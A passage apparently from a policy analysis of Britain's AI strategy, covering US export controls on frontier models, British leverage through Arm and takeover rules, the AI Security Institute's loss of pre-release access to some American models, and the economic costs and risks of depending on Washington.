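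Ownership strongly affects who could use the technology in a dispute. The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 also applied to foreign employees of American AI companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A similar order covering Gemini could lock DeepMind's British researchers out of a model they had helped build.

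Britain has more control over Arm, because exporting the company's most advanced designs can require a British licence. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its best server designs to Alibaba because it expected both the American and British governments to refuse permission. In that case, British technology helped the American side of the rivalry.

Since January 2022 the government has also been able to block takeovers that threaten national security, a power it did not have when Google bought DeepMind. It could block the sale of a company like Fractile to a foreign buyer, but foreign investors can still buy large stakes. One of Fractile's latest backers is CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

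### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review and another £120 million in the autumn 2026 Budget, so it has far more money than most groups that test AI independently.

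The Institute's access to unreleased American models is voluntary and has become less reliable. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the Institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had done so. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, and the Cabinet Office had reportedly already ordered an urgent study of the risk of losing access to new American models.

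Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the American government had tested them. An American official said Washington wanted time to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The request would delay British testing rather than end it. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

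The Institute can test most leading Chinese models without permission because they are open-weight, which helps it compare the two countries. Its estimate of how far open-weight models trail on cybersecurity tests is one of the few from neither an American nor a Chinese organisation. Claims about the gap affect export controls and proposals for a slowdown, so a measurement by a government that is not leading the race is valuable. However, Britain is an American ally, and Beijing may not accept it as neutral.

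Losing access to American models would make the comparison less accurate, because the restrictions that protect America's lead could also make it look smaller. Suppose a Chinese model matches the best American model the Institute has tested, which came out four months earlier. If an American company has a stronger model that only approved American organisations can use, the true gap is larger than four months. Mythos 5.1 is one such model, and Anthropic promotes it particularly for cybersecurity.

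### What Britain gains and risks by relying on Washington

The case for alignment with Washington rests mainly on money. The £31 billion that American companies promised is more than 15 times the £2 billion budget for public compute. Even the £20 billion that British executives want would not buy independence. It equals about $27 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion cost of the first one-gigawatt phase of Stargate UAE, and most of it would probably be spent on American chips.

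Close ties with the United States also give Britain early access to some American models and a share in military work. In September 2026 the two governments announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems for defence, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*. Britain would have no domestic frontier developer to turn to if it broke with Washington.

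But much of the promised computing has not arrived, and concessions might not bring it sooner. The digital services tax raises roughly £800 million a year, more than the whole AI package in the autumn Budget. Giving up the tax might revive the Tech Prosperity Deal, but it would not connect the Loughton site to the grid. Faster grid connections would help both British and American builders, and Britain can work on those without US agreement.

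Washington has much more power over Britain's access to models. The June export controls and the White House's request about testing both came from American security policy, which British investment in power lines cannot change. Closer ties might win Britain exemptions, although it was already one of America's closest allies when both measures took effect. In June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested a technology partnership with the EU similar to the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). That could give both sides more bargaining power, but the EU depends on American models too.

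An American bust would hurt Britain through cancelled investment. If companies had planned to spend the £31 billion evenly over four years, losing it would remove almost £8 billion a year, equal to about 0.25% of British GDP. The effect on GDP would be smaller, because much of the money would have gone on imported chips. The British company Nscale is also exposed, because it expects Microsoft and Anthropic to be its main customers and filed in September to list its shares in the United States. For now, slow grid connections limit the damage a bust could do, because they have delayed the construction of data centres that might otherwise be left empty.
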